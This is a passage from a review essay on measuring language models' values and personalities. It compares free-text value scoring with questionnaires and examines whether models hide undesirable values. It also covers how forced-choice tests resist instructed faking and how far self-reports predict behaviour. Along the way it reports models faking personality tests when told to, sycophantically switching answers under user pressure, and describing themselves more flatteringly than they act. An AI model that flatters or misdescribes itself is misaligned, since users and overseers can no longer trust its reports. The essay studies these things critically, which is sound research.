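ValueBench also reads values from free answers, but it did poorly. Its correlations between the Schwartz values were almost all positive too, and its average for the related pairs was about zero. Free text alone therefore doesn't explain GPV's success. The dilemmas, the shared pool of statements or the scorer must have contributed.

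In the last comparison, Ye and colleagues tested which measure best predicts safety. They took each model's safety score from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful and risky requests. They then trained a simple classifier that uses two models' value scores to predict which model is safer. They used nine models for training, four for choosing the best version and four for testing, and repeated this with 30 random splits.

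| Measure | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56.7% | 26.0 |
| ValueBench | 67.8% | 20.6 |
| GPV | 85.6% | 14.1 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so self-reports were barely useful. The margins are wide because four test models make only six pairs. Each figure is also the measure's best result across the sets of values. GPV reached 86% with Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as long-term orientation, but only 73% with the Schwartz values.

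The larger problem is that GPV and the questionnaires used different material. For this test, GPV analyzed the models' answers to 100 prompts from the safety benchmark's own data. Those answers directly show whether a model helps with dangerous requests, and a questionnaire contains nothing comparable. The result shows that GPV extracts useful information from text, but it is weaker evidence about whether the self-reports were dishonest.

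### A value system built from the models' own text

GPV needs a list of values to score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPV itself to build a new one in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. They collected statements from models' answers in earlier datasets and had a model called Kaleido name the values behind them. They then added the words from ValueLex, removed near-duplicates and kept 123 values.

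The next step was to find out which of these values rise and fall together. The researchers took 33 models and gave each of them 21 different system prompts, which made 693 subjects. Each subject answered one advice question for each of the 123 values, and GPV scored the answers. Principal component analysis, which looks for groups of scores that vary together, then produced five factors:

- social responsibility (equity, empathy, teamwork)
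- risk-taking (challenge, boldness, adventure)
- rule-following (order, responsibility, prudence)
- self-competence (confidence, impact, achievement)
- rationality (objectivity, logic)

Pleasure, the closest relative of hedonism among the 123 values, belongs to risk-taking.

The five factors predicted relative safety with 87% accuracy, compared with 74% for the ten Schwartz values and 81% for Schwartz's four broader groups of those values. These results overlap, with standard deviations of 9 to 16 points. The five factors also fit the data better, with a comparative fit index of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the four groups and 0.23 for the ten values. Psychologists usually want at least 0.90, so none of the three fits well.

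The main reservation is that the five factors may describe how values cluster when models play characters, which could differ from how they cluster by default. Of the 21 prompts, one was the standard "You are a helpful assistant" and the other 20 were short personas that told the model what to desire, such as wealth, safety or life's pleasures. The personas gave the researchers the variety they needed, which ValueLex's method of changing the randomness settings probably would not have done.

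### Whether models hide their hedonism

*Large language model psychometrics*, the review by Ye and colleagues, reports that models avoid reporting less desirable values "(e.g., hedonism)" in direct self-reports but reveal them under indirect prompts. It cites the psycho-lexical paper for this claim, then warns that too much tuning for desirability could make models uniform. Haoran Ye of Peking University is the first author of the review, the psycho-lexical paper and the GPV paper, so the three are not independent.

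In Appendix C of the psycho-lexical paper, Ye and colleagues criticise ValueLex for asking models about their values directly. As evidence, they checked whether each Schwartz value had a close match among the words that ValueLex had collected. They measured closeness with embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and required a similarity of at least 0.53. Achievement, self-direction and hedonism had no match. For each of these three values, they list a few statements that models made in response to indirect questions. The statements for hedonism are about enjoying the lifestyle in a new city, pursuing joyful projects, and believing that art should bring joy and not financial stress.

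This only weakly supports the claim. Achievement and self-direction are widely admired, so social desirability bias is unlikely to have kept them off the list, and whatever kept them off may also have excluded hedonism. The matching to Schwartz's values may be part of the cause, since ValueLex's published words include freedom, creativity and independence, which Schwartz counts as self-direction, and leisure, which is at least close to hedonism.

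Leaving a value off a short list is also different from denying it, and people asked to name their values in a few words would rarely write "hedonism" either. The examples are mild, too. Telling a user to consider whether they would enjoy living in a city is ordinary advice, and it hardly shows that the model itself values pleasure. The appendix doesn't count how often such statements occur or compare the same model's direct and indirect answers.

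The GPV paper publishes every score, which makes that comparison possible. Fifteen of the 17 models gave usable self-reports on hedonism, and all 15 scored between 0.56 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. In free text, the 17 models scored between −0.11 and 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models readily endorsed hedonism on the questionnaire but were close to neutral in their own words.

Because the two scales differ, the comparison uses the ranking of the ten values within each model. In free text, hedonism ranked seventh in 15 models and eighth in the other two. In the self-reports, it ranked higher than this in 14 of the 15 models, with ties counted at their average position. If models were underreporting hedonism on the questionnaire, it should have ranked lower there. A likely reason they did not underreport it is that the questionnaire describes people who like to have fun and enjoy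 life, and never uses the word "hedonism".

Other indirect measures don't support the claim. Biedma and colleagues scored GPT-4, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B on the Schwartz values and found that hedonism had little relevance to the models, which they attributed to the models' lack of experience. ValueBench and GPV give different results about which models are hedonistic. ValueBench gives Llama 2 7B a 9.67 out of 10 and Google's Gemma 7B only 3.33, while GPV puts them at 0.07 and 0.03. The two models' self-reports are identical, at 0.78. These results don't meet Section 1's test for a hidden tendency, which was that unrelated indirect measures should give the same profile.

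Even the assumption that training makes hedonism undesirable is uncertain. In another part of the psycho-lexical paper, Ye and colleagues estimated how strongly an ideal answer should express each value, using about 16,000 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. The estimated target was 1.0, the maximum, for hedonism and benevolence, and 0 for power and achievement. The method mostly produces all-or-nothing targets, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the result gives no sign that the people who compared these answers disliked hedonism, and without such a dislike, training would have been unlikely to teach a model to hide it.

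What remains is that models asked to list their values don't volunteer hedonism.

### Power, and where the two scales have their zero

Power should be a better test of social desirability bias, since most people rank it near the bottom of their values. A model with this bias should score lower on power in a questionnaire than in its free text.

Self-report scores run from 0 to 1 and GPV's free-text scores run from −1 to 1, so comparing them requires a conversion. The obvious formula is 2*x* − 1, where *x* is the self-report score. GPT-4 Turbo's self-report score for power was 0.17, which becomes 2 × 0.17 − 1 = −0.66. Its free text scored −0.24, so its questionnaire answers were more negative about power, as social desirability bias would predict. Llama 2 7B showed the opposite pattern, with a self-report score of 0.44, which becomes −0.12, and a free-text score of −0.40.

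Llama 2 is the more typical of the two. Of the 15 models with both scores, 11 had a higher interest in power in their self-reports than in their free text, three had a lower one, and one had equal scores. A tendency to give high ratings can explain this pattern, but a bias toward flattering answers can't.

The formula treats 0.5 as a neutral self-report and 0 as a complete rejection, but judging by the published scores, both values appear to be too low. The questionnaire uses ratings from 1 to 6 and has three items on power. Every published power score is a multiple of 1/18, as it would be if the average rating were divided by 6. If the researchers did this, the lowest possible score is 0.17 and the midpoint is 0.58. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.17 would then mean that it gave all three items the lowest rating. Converting from the original ratings instead, with (6*x* − 3.5) / 2.5, changes the results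 somewhat.

| Value and model | Self-report as published | Converted by 2*x* − 1 | Converted from ratings of 1 to 6 | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −0.24 |
| Power, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.39 | −0.22 | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| Power, Llama 2 7B | 0.44 | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| Hedonism, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Hedonism, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
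| Hedonism, Llama 2 7B | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

Changing the conversion reverses which measure of power is higher for GPT-3.5 Turbo and shrinks the gap for Llama 2 from 0.28 to 0.07. The self-report on power is now higher than the free-text score in ten models and lower in five, so the direction of the gap still varies by model. On hedonism, the self-report is higher in 12 of 15 models under either conversion.

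Even the second conversion doesn't guarantee that the zeros match. The middle of the questionnaire's scale lies between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me", which is already mild agreement. GPV's zero is the point where supporting and opposing statements balance. Nobody has shown that a model with no particular leaning toward power would score zero on both scales.

Correlations don't depend on the zero point, and they show little agreement between the two measures. Across the 15 models, self-reported and free-text scores correlate at about 0.3 for power and about −0.15 for hedonism. With so few models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The free-text scores for power are also based on very little text. ValueLlama found only 201 statements relevant to power in the answers of all 17 models (about 12 per model), compared with 7,188 for achievement.

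GPT-4 Turbo does fit the review's claim, since it scores lower on both hedonism and power in its self-reports than in its free text. It was also among the most capable of the 17 models, and GPT-4 showed the largest shift when Salecha and colleagues varied the number of questionnaire items. Perhaps only capable models bias their self-reports toward socially desirable answers. One model that answered once is not enough to establish this, but the comparison is worth repeating with current models.

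### How the questions and the scorer shape the result

GPV's questions are dilemmas by design. GPT-4o was instructed to come up with situations in which values conflict, because direct questions can produce "generic or overly favorable responses". A model can endorse both pleasure and duty on a questionnaire but has to choose between them in a dilemma. Someone can rate both highly, still advise finishing a report before going to a party, and be honest in both answers. The counts for hedonism, with 323 statements in support and 228 against, look like this kind of weighing. The free-text scores may therefore be lower because the questions are harder.

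One defense of dilemmas is that priorities matter more than endorsements. Users bring models real conflicts, and a value that a model always ranks below the competing one has little effect on its advice. There is also some evidence that GPV's results don't depend entirely on the questions. Ye and colleagues measured the five psycho-lexical factors twice for each of 17 models, once with value questions and once with prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. A model's two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average, but each correlation rests on only five numbers, and it was only 0.19 for Mistral 7B v0.1.

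But the scorer could also produce this agreement. If ValueLlama tends to detect certain values in any text, it will detect them in both sets of answers. Its scores for spirituality suggest such a tendency. All 17 models scored between 0.85 and 1.00, while on ValueBench the same models ranged from 3.0 to 8.67 out of 10. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on spirituality (1.00) than on benevolence, which is implausible for a chatbot. GPV's rule of ignoring statements without a clear direction may be partly responsible, because a few polite remarks about spirituality would be enough for a nearly perfect score.

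ValueLlama was also trained partly on examples labelled by other language models, though people checked the quality of those examples. If language models tend to be generous in labelling text as supporting a good value, ValueLlama may do the same. Human raters could measure this effect by scoring the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the GPV paper, people checked how text was split into statements, but only for blogs.

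Finally, a model can also give the admirable answer to a dilemma. A question about whether to defend an unfairly criticised friend is recognisable as a moral test, perhaps more so than a single questionnaire item. GPV's scores for benevolence, one of the most admired values, lie between 0.87 and 1.00 for all 17 models. The highest self-report score, 0.88, converts to 0.76 or 0.70 on GPV's scale, depending on the conversion used. Every model with both scores therefore scored higher on benevolence in free text than on the questionnaire, and most scored lower on power. Subject to the usual caution about the zero points, the indirect measure gave the more flattering results. Neither method measures what models do when something is at stake, which requires behavioural tests.

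## Telling models to fake, and a questionnaire built to resist it

Free text and questionnaires differ in their questions, scoring and scales, so a gap between their results could have many causes. Switching a questionnaire to forced choice changes much less, because the respondent still judges ready-made statements about itself, but in pairs. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Kensuke Okada, Yui Furukawa and Kyosuke Bunji told models to fake a personality test and measured how much harder forced choice made faking.

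The researchers tested nine models in December 2025, three versions each of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Each model answered as 50 invented personas. The researchers drew every persona's Big Five scores at random, using the correlations between traits that earlier research had found in people. They described each trait in a sentence of adjectives, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show its strength. Because they had assigned the scores themselves, they knew each persona's true scores, which nobody knows for real people.

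Each persona completed the questionnaire four times. In one format, the model rated 60 statements separately from 1 to 7. In the other, it saw the same statements as 30 pairs and answered from 1 (the left one is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate), with 4 for "about the same". It completed each format once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give "a really good impression".

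### Why matched pairs are harder to fake

A respondent who rates "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" separately can give both a 7 and look both agreeable and conscientious. When the two statements form a pair, the respondent can't favor one without ranking the other lower.

This works only if the statements are equally desirable. If the first one were paired with "Shirk my duties", anyone who wanted to look good would know which to choose. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every statement 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9, and an optimization program chose the 30 best-matched pairs that covered all five traits equally. It paired "Treat all people equally" with "Complete tasks successfully", which both averaged 9.00, and also paired unflattering statements, such as "Need a push to get started" (2.78) and "Find it difficult to approach others" (2.83).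 The largest gap within any pair was 0.18 points.

Research on people suggests that matching statements closely in desirability is worthwhile. In *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*, Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024) had 573 people answer either Likert items or graded pairs, first honestly and then as if applying for a job. The effect of faking on each pair correlated almost perfectly with the difference in desirability between its two statements.

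### Measuring the shift

For each model, format and trait, Okada and colleagues subtracted every persona's honest score from its look-good score. They measured bias as the average of these shifts divided by their standard deviation. They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a more desirable profile. Here is an invented example with three personas and one trait, agreeableness.

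| Persona | Honest score | Look-good score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The average shift is 0.8 and the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.2, so the bias is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.0. For neuroticism, shifts of −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6 would give −4.0, and reversing the sign would make it 4.0.

The measure depends heavily on how uniform the shifts are. If they had been 1.8, 0.8 and −0.2, their average would still be 0.8, but their standard deviation would be 1.0 and the bias only 0.8. Researchers who study faking in people often divide by the standard deviation of the honest scores instead. In the table, that standard deviation is 1.0, which would make the bias 0.8 rather than 4.0.

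Okada and colleagues describe the models' shifts on Likert items as comparable to those in a meta-analysis of people told to fake. Schulte and colleagues report that the meta-analysis found average shifts of 0.75 standard deviations for Likert items and 0.41 for forced choice. If the two sets of shifts are in different units, similar numbers don't mean similar amounts of faking.

### Why counting choices is not enough

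The simplest way to score forced choice is to give a trait one point whenever the respondent prefers its statement. With 30 pairs, everyone gets 30 points in total, so one trait can gain only if another loses. One person might be very agreeable and nearly as conscientious, while another is rather disagreeable and even less conscientious. Both would choose the agreeable statement over the conscientious one every time, so they would get identical scores. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, explains that such counts can be used to compare one person's traits with each other, but not to compare people.

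Okada and colleagues instead used a scoring model based on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each statement a weight *a* for how strongly the statement reflects its trait, with a minus sign if agreement lowers the trait score. If *θ* is the respondent's level on a trait, the preference for the right statement over the left one is

- preference = (*a*<sub>right</sub> × *θ*<sub>right</sub> − *a*<sub>left</sub> × *θ*<sub>left</sub>) / √2

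The scoring model turns this preference into probabilities for the answers 1 to 7 and estimates the weights and trait levels that best explain all the answers together.

Unequal weights make people comparable. Suppose the right statement has a weight of 1.0 and the left one a weight of 0.6. A respondent with a level of 2 on both traits has a preference of (2.0 − 1.2) / √2 = 0.57 and leans toward the right statement, while one with a level of −2 on both has a preference of −0.57 and leans toward the left. With equal weights, both preferences would be zero, and answers to this pair couldn't distinguish the two respondents.

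The most informative pairs combine a statement that raises its trait score with one that lowers it. But one statement is usually flattering and the other unflattering, so these pairs are easy to fake. Bürkner calls this a paradox of comparative tests, because the pairs that best resist faking also give the least information about how people differ overall.

The inventory of Okada and colleagues only appears to avoid the paradox. Twelve of its 30 pairs combine the two kinds of statement, but all 12 include a statement about neuroticism, the one trait on which a low score is desirable. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure". If the researchers had called the trait emotional stability and scored it in the other direction, none of the 30 pairs would be mixed.

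Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) write in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* that this kind of relabelling "only relocates the problem". Pairs that point in the same direction show the differences between a respondent's traits well, but reveal little about the traits' overall level. In their simulations, scores from such pairs remained partly relative even with 30 traits, whereas Okada and colleagues measured five. However, the simulations used plain choices, which carry less information than a seven-point comparison.

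### What the nine models did

With Likert items, the instruction to look good made every model's scores more desirable on every trait, and these 45 shifts (nine models times five traits) were consistently large. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. The bias fell for every model, and fell most for those that had shifted furthest on Likert items.

A few models still shifted noticeably in the paired format. A company's more capable models only sometimes shifted less than its smaller ones, and the experiment can't show which features of training affect how much a model shifts.

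The measure probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat. The paired format collected 30 answers per questionnaire, against 60 for Likert items, so its scores are likely to be noisier. Noise makes the shifts less uniform, which lowers the measured bias even if the average shift stays the same, as in the invented example. Noise can't explain all of the improvement, because for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the average profiles under the two instructions also came much closer together.

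### Removing the bias without removing the differences

A test that gave every respondent the same score would show no bias, but it would also be useless. A drop in bias therefore means little until the researchers show that the test still distinguishes between respondents.

Okada and colleagues checked this by correlating the trait levels they had assigned to the 50 personas with the levels the test recovered. They treat correlations of 0.70 or more as strong and those between 0.50 and 0.70 as acceptable. Under the honest instruction, Likert items usually recovered the personas better, but most models stayed at 0.50 or above with matched pairs. Some of the loss may come from matched pairs producing half as many answers, and a fairer comparison would give both formats the same number.

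Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, report that when people fake their answers to Likert items, the average score rises and the spread narrows, because respondents shift their answers toward the same ideal without becoming more alike themselves.

The recovery check has a weakness, though, because the look-good instruction pushes all five traits in the admirable direction at once. When both traits in a pair rise by the same amount and the weights are equal, the preference between the statements doesn't change. This cancellation makes the format resistant to faking, but it applies equally to a persona who really is admirable in every respect. A low bias may therefore mean either that the model stopped inflating its answers or that the pairs can't register the inflation.

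Good recovery doesn't show whether the test measures absolute trait levels or only relative ones, because the personas' traits were correlated. Given those correlations, a test that perfectly measured each persona's traits relative to each other, but didn't measure the persona's overall level at all, would still have a recovery of about 0.74, which counts as strong. The published results are therefore compatible with a test that can show whether a model is more agreeable than conscientious but can hardly show whether one model has a better character than another.

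The trade-off that Okada and colleagues plot also uses only recovery under the honest instruction. Suppose a model told to look good answers "about the same" to every pair. All 50 personas would then get nearly the same scores. High honest scores would fall and low ones would rise, so the average shift would be close to zero. The measure would record almost no bias, even though the answers would no longer contain any information about the personas.

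Similarly, in Schulte and colleagues' experiment with people, graded pairs reduced the inflation of scores, but the faked scores were no more closely related to the honest ones than with Likert items. Under some conditions, the relationship was negative. An employer choosing the best of many applicants would have gained nothing from the lower averages. Reporting the same correlation for models, between their honest and look-good scores, would show whether matched pairs preserve the differences between models when they try to look good.

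### Who decides what is desirable

Two models rated how desirable the statements were, and both then took the test. This is a reasonable choice here, though it may look circular, because a model that fakes has to follow its own idea of what people admire. Its ratings may therefore predict its choices better than a human panel's would. The two models' ratings agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of .993), and on a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with average ratings from people.

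But the other seven models may rate desirability differently, and the check against people used single adjectives, not the statements in the test. Nearly equal ratings at the ends of the scale can also hide real differences. For example, the test pairs "Cut others to pieces", rated 1.00, with "Dislike myself", rated 1.02, though many people would much rather admit to the second.

Matching also assumes that respondents agree on what is desirable. Kleinbub and Seitz (2026), in *When perceptions of social desirability differ*, explain that desirability stops influencing the choice only when all the statements in a set are equally desirable. A pair can be equally desirable to one group but not to another. For instance, "Contradict others" (3.23) and "Am not interested in abstract ideas" (3.17) would be a poor match wherever open disagreement is considered very rude. Okada and colleagues accept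 that norms vary and recommend collecting new ratings before using the inventory in another language or culture.

### Faking on request and flattering unprompted

A model that fakes when told to is following an instruction, and earlier work had already shown that models can do this. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) gave four AI systems two personality tests of the kind employers use. GPT-4 faked better than 99.6% of a student sample on the easier test, and better than 91.8% on the one designed to be harder to fake. But in a later study, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) compared 100 runs of ChatGPT with 100 working adults and found that ChatGPT didn't consistently do better unless it was coached.

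People usually fake less than they are able to. Martínez and Salgado found larger effects in experiments than among real job applicants. An older meta-analysis cited by Schulte and colleagues found an average effect of 0.73 standard deviations for people instructed to fake and 0.30 for people with a real incentive. The ratio may not be the same for models, but there is little reason to expect them to fake as much in practice as they can when instructed to.

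GPT-4's uninstructed shift in larger batches of items is better evidence of a habit, which the instructed-faking design can't measure. Both of its prompts identify the task as a personality questionnaire, so a model that gives flattering answers whenever it recognizes a test would also give them under the honest instruction. That bias would appear in both scores and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. It would not affect recovery either, because adding the same amount to every persona's score leaves a correlation unchanged. A direct test would present the matched pairs in small and large batches, with no instruction to look good.

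The personas also limit the conclusion. The prompt told each model to answer as the person described, so the look-good condition measured how a model portrays someone who is trying to impress. An instruction to look good may affect a model's description of itself differently, or hardly at all.

### Forced choice when models describe themselves

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) did ask models about themselves in an earlier comparison, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. They gave six models a 120-item Big Five inventory, once as Likert items and once in sets of three statements that the models ranked by similarity to their "nature as an AI". They did not tell the models to fake. In the ranked version, a trait gained a point when its statement ranked first and lost a point when it ranked last, with the signs reversed for statements that count against the trait.

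The paper reports that five of the six models answered more consistently with forced choice. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.92 out of 1 with rankings and 0.73 with Likert items. But these figures aren't comparable, because the two indices measure different things. The ranking index measures how often a model keeps two statements in the same order when researchers rearrange the set. It can't fall below 0.5, and random answers would score about 0.66. The Likert index compares answers to ordinary and reversed items, and random answers would score close to 1.

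The Likert figures are still informative on their own. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.33, meaning its averages on ordinary and reversed items were 4.7 points apart on a seven-point scale. Ranking statements avoids this large response bias because the model can't favor high numbers.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) calls this attempt to adapt forced choice to models a "partial success" and keeps Likert items for its own questionnaire. A newer comparison, *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), found that the format made little difference when nobody asked the model to look good. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose one of three ways to handle the character's emotions or rated all three. The links between the characters' traits and their strategies were largely the same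 in both formats. For instance, more conscientious characters expressed their real feelings less either way.

The profiles that Li and colleagues found are more relevant to social desirability bias than the consistency scores. In both formats, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and extraversion. With rankings, extraversion was much lower and conscientiousness moved clearly ahead of agreeableness. Because the profile was still flattering with rankings, a habit of rating every good statement highly can't explain it, so the models may have been describing real tendencies.

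They may also have picked the more admirable statement in each set, since Li and colleagues allowed gaps of up to two points on a ten-point scale, more than ten times the largest gap in the newer inventory. A stricter test would have models answer the newer inventory's closely matched pairs as themselves, without a persona. If conscientiousness still came out on top, the next step would be to check whether the models work conscientiously.

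## What models say about themselves and what they do

Researchers can check a flattering self-report by giving the model a task and observing its behavior. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, one with 12 models and two with 25 each, and all three found that self-reports predict behavior poorly.

Self-reports can predict behavior poorly without being flattering. Suppose three models rate their own patience at 5, 6 and 7, while their conduct deserves a 3, a 4 and a 5. Each model overrates itself by two points, but the ratings put the models in the right order and correlate perfectly with their conduct. If the ratings were 5, 3 and 4 instead, their average would be exactly right, but the order would be wrong and the correlation would be −0.5. Social desirability bias would make models describe themselves as more admirable than they behave, but most of the published figures measure whether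 the ratings put models in the right order, not whether they are too high.

### Five tasks borrowed from psychology

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and a second one on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Six of the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The other six were large and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models then did tasks that measured five kinds of behavior:

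- Risk-taking: the model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and the first bad card costs points and ends the game.
- Stereotyping: the model sorts words such as "peace" and "hostile" under the names of two social groups.
- Overconfidence: the model answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compare its confidence with its accuracy.
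- Inconsistency: the model sees its own answer again and gives a second confidence rating.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then sees it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The score is how often it switches.

Han and colleagues used research on people to set an expected direction for most pairs of trait and task. For example, people with good self-regulation take fewer risks. They then checked whether the models showed the same directions. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait was clearly better than chance. Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was the only model clearly better than chance. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but their margins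 of error included 50%.

The figures for single models come from runs that varied very little. Each model took every test 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The system prompts were an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". If a model described itself accurately and behaved the same way every time, this analysis could not detect the match. Chance-level agreement within one model is therefore weak evidence that its self-description is wrong.

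A second experiment partly answers this objection, because it made the self-reports vary. Han and colleagues gave the models an agreeable persona and measured how well self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy each predicted whether the prompt contained it. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (a coefficient of about 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not the number of cards.

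This is good evidence that a prompt can change a model's self-description without changing much else. It is less clear that the behavior should have changed. A kind person can keep a moral judgment when someone disagrees, and kindness can't show in the wording when the only allowed answers are "yes" and "no".

Han and colleagues also compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. But only the tuned versions did the behavioral tasks, so the study can't show whether tuning changed behavior too.

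### From a statement to a scored action

Playing a card game is very different from answering a questionnaire item about being sociable. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios much closer to the questionnaires, each written from an individual statement in a test of empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness. The study tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.

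One of the statements is "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." The researchers phrased all the statements as advice because chatbots mostly advise users. Agreeing with this one should indicate less impulsiveness, since the questionnaires treat putting the present before the future as a sign of impulsiveness. The ratings and counts in the following steps are invented to show how the scoring works.

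1. The model rates its agreement from 1 to 7. If it answers 6, the reversed score for impulsiveness is 8 − 6 = 2.
2. The model receives a message from a user with some savings. The user can put the money into a retirement fund or spend a year traveling while still young, and fears ending up with a healthy bank account and no memories. Investing supports the statement and the year off opposes it. Three people had to confirm a match like this for every scenario.
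3. The model replies in at most two sentences and must recommend one of the two options. It does this 20 times.
4. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each reply and decides which option it recommends. If 14 replies recommend the year off, the model's rate for the impulsive action is 14/20, or 70%.
5. Ten people say which option they prefer, and a neutral answer counts as half a vote for each. If four choose the year off, five choose investing and one is neutral, the human rate is 45%.

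In one case with published answers, a user can book a cheap trip to Iceland, but the offer expires in five minutes and they haven't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, while all the human raters preferred to wait.

The researchers wrote 16 scenarios for each statement and kept 2,357 after the checks. To compare behavior with self-reports, they used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. Scenarios with an obvious answer reveal little about a model's leanings, because even a model that generally favors caution would be right to recommend acting fast in an emergency. When the researchers included every scenario, the relationship between self-report and behavior was even weaker.

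All 25 models rated themselves below 4, the midpoint, on impulsiveness. Most then recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In the three studies, this is the clearest case of behavior that is less flattering than the self-report.

The other traits showed no such clear pattern. A model's self-rating often failed to predict where it would rank among the 25 models. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably lead to more advice in line with it, and for several traits the relationship was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret these negative trends as a sign that there is no relationship, not as a stable reversal.

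Even the gap on impulsiveness may be smaller than it looks. The midpoints of the two scales may not match, as with the questionnaire and free-text scores for power. The scenarios were also limited to ones that divided people, so someone who sincerely believes in thinking before acting could still choose the impulsive option in half of them. The human raters answered the scenarios but did not rate themselves on the statements. If they had also rated themselves below 4, they would have shown the same kind of gap as the models.

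The instruction to pick one option probably matters too. Without it, most models often replied that both options were possible. This hedging is a form of deliberation, so forbidding it may make a model look more impulsive than its users would find it. Also, a model that recommends a year of travel is giving advice about someone else's life, not acting on its own impulse.

### A questionnaire written for language models

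Perhaps self-reports fail because the traits are human ones that don't fit models. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 240 statements about things that chatbots do, such as giving more background than the user asked for. Models from 17 developers rated every statement 30 times. Statements whose ratings rose and fell together formed five scales:

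- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution and refusal)
- boldness (originality, confidence and strong opinions)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers that nobody asked for)

The behavioral measure used 2,500 answers, with each of the 25 models answering 20 everyday prompts five times. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the five traits, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the models.

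| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, which suggests the models differed in stable ways, but the models' self-reports mostly failed to predict those differences. Guardedness provides the strongest evidence, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average.

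Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 70% of the highest value possible given the noise in the ratings, but with 25 models it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The main weakness is the choice of prompts. Only four of the 20 were meant to bring out caution, and a guarded model has little reason to refuse a request for a restaurant recommendation. On those four prompts, self-reported guardedness correlated at 0.35 with the human ratings. There were too few ratings to rely on this figure, but a larger set of risky requests might reveal a real link. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness across all the prompts, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error.

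### Which way the gaps run

Impulsiveness is the only trait for which the level models report differs from the level they show in their behavior in the direction that social desirability bias predicts. For the other traits, the studies can show only whether models with more flattering self-reports behaved better or worse than the other models. Unless otherwise noted, the table's Big Five and self-regulation results pool all 12 of Han and colleagues' models.

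| Trait | Behavior of models with more flattering self-reports |
|---|---|
| Openness | Better: less sycophancy and less stereotyping |
| Self-regulation | Better on one task: less overconfidence |
| Conscientiousness | Mixed: less sycophancy but more overconfidence |
| Agreeableness | Mixed: more sycophancy among large models, less among small ones |
| Low neuroticism | Worse: more sycophancy |
| Extraversion | No reliable difference |
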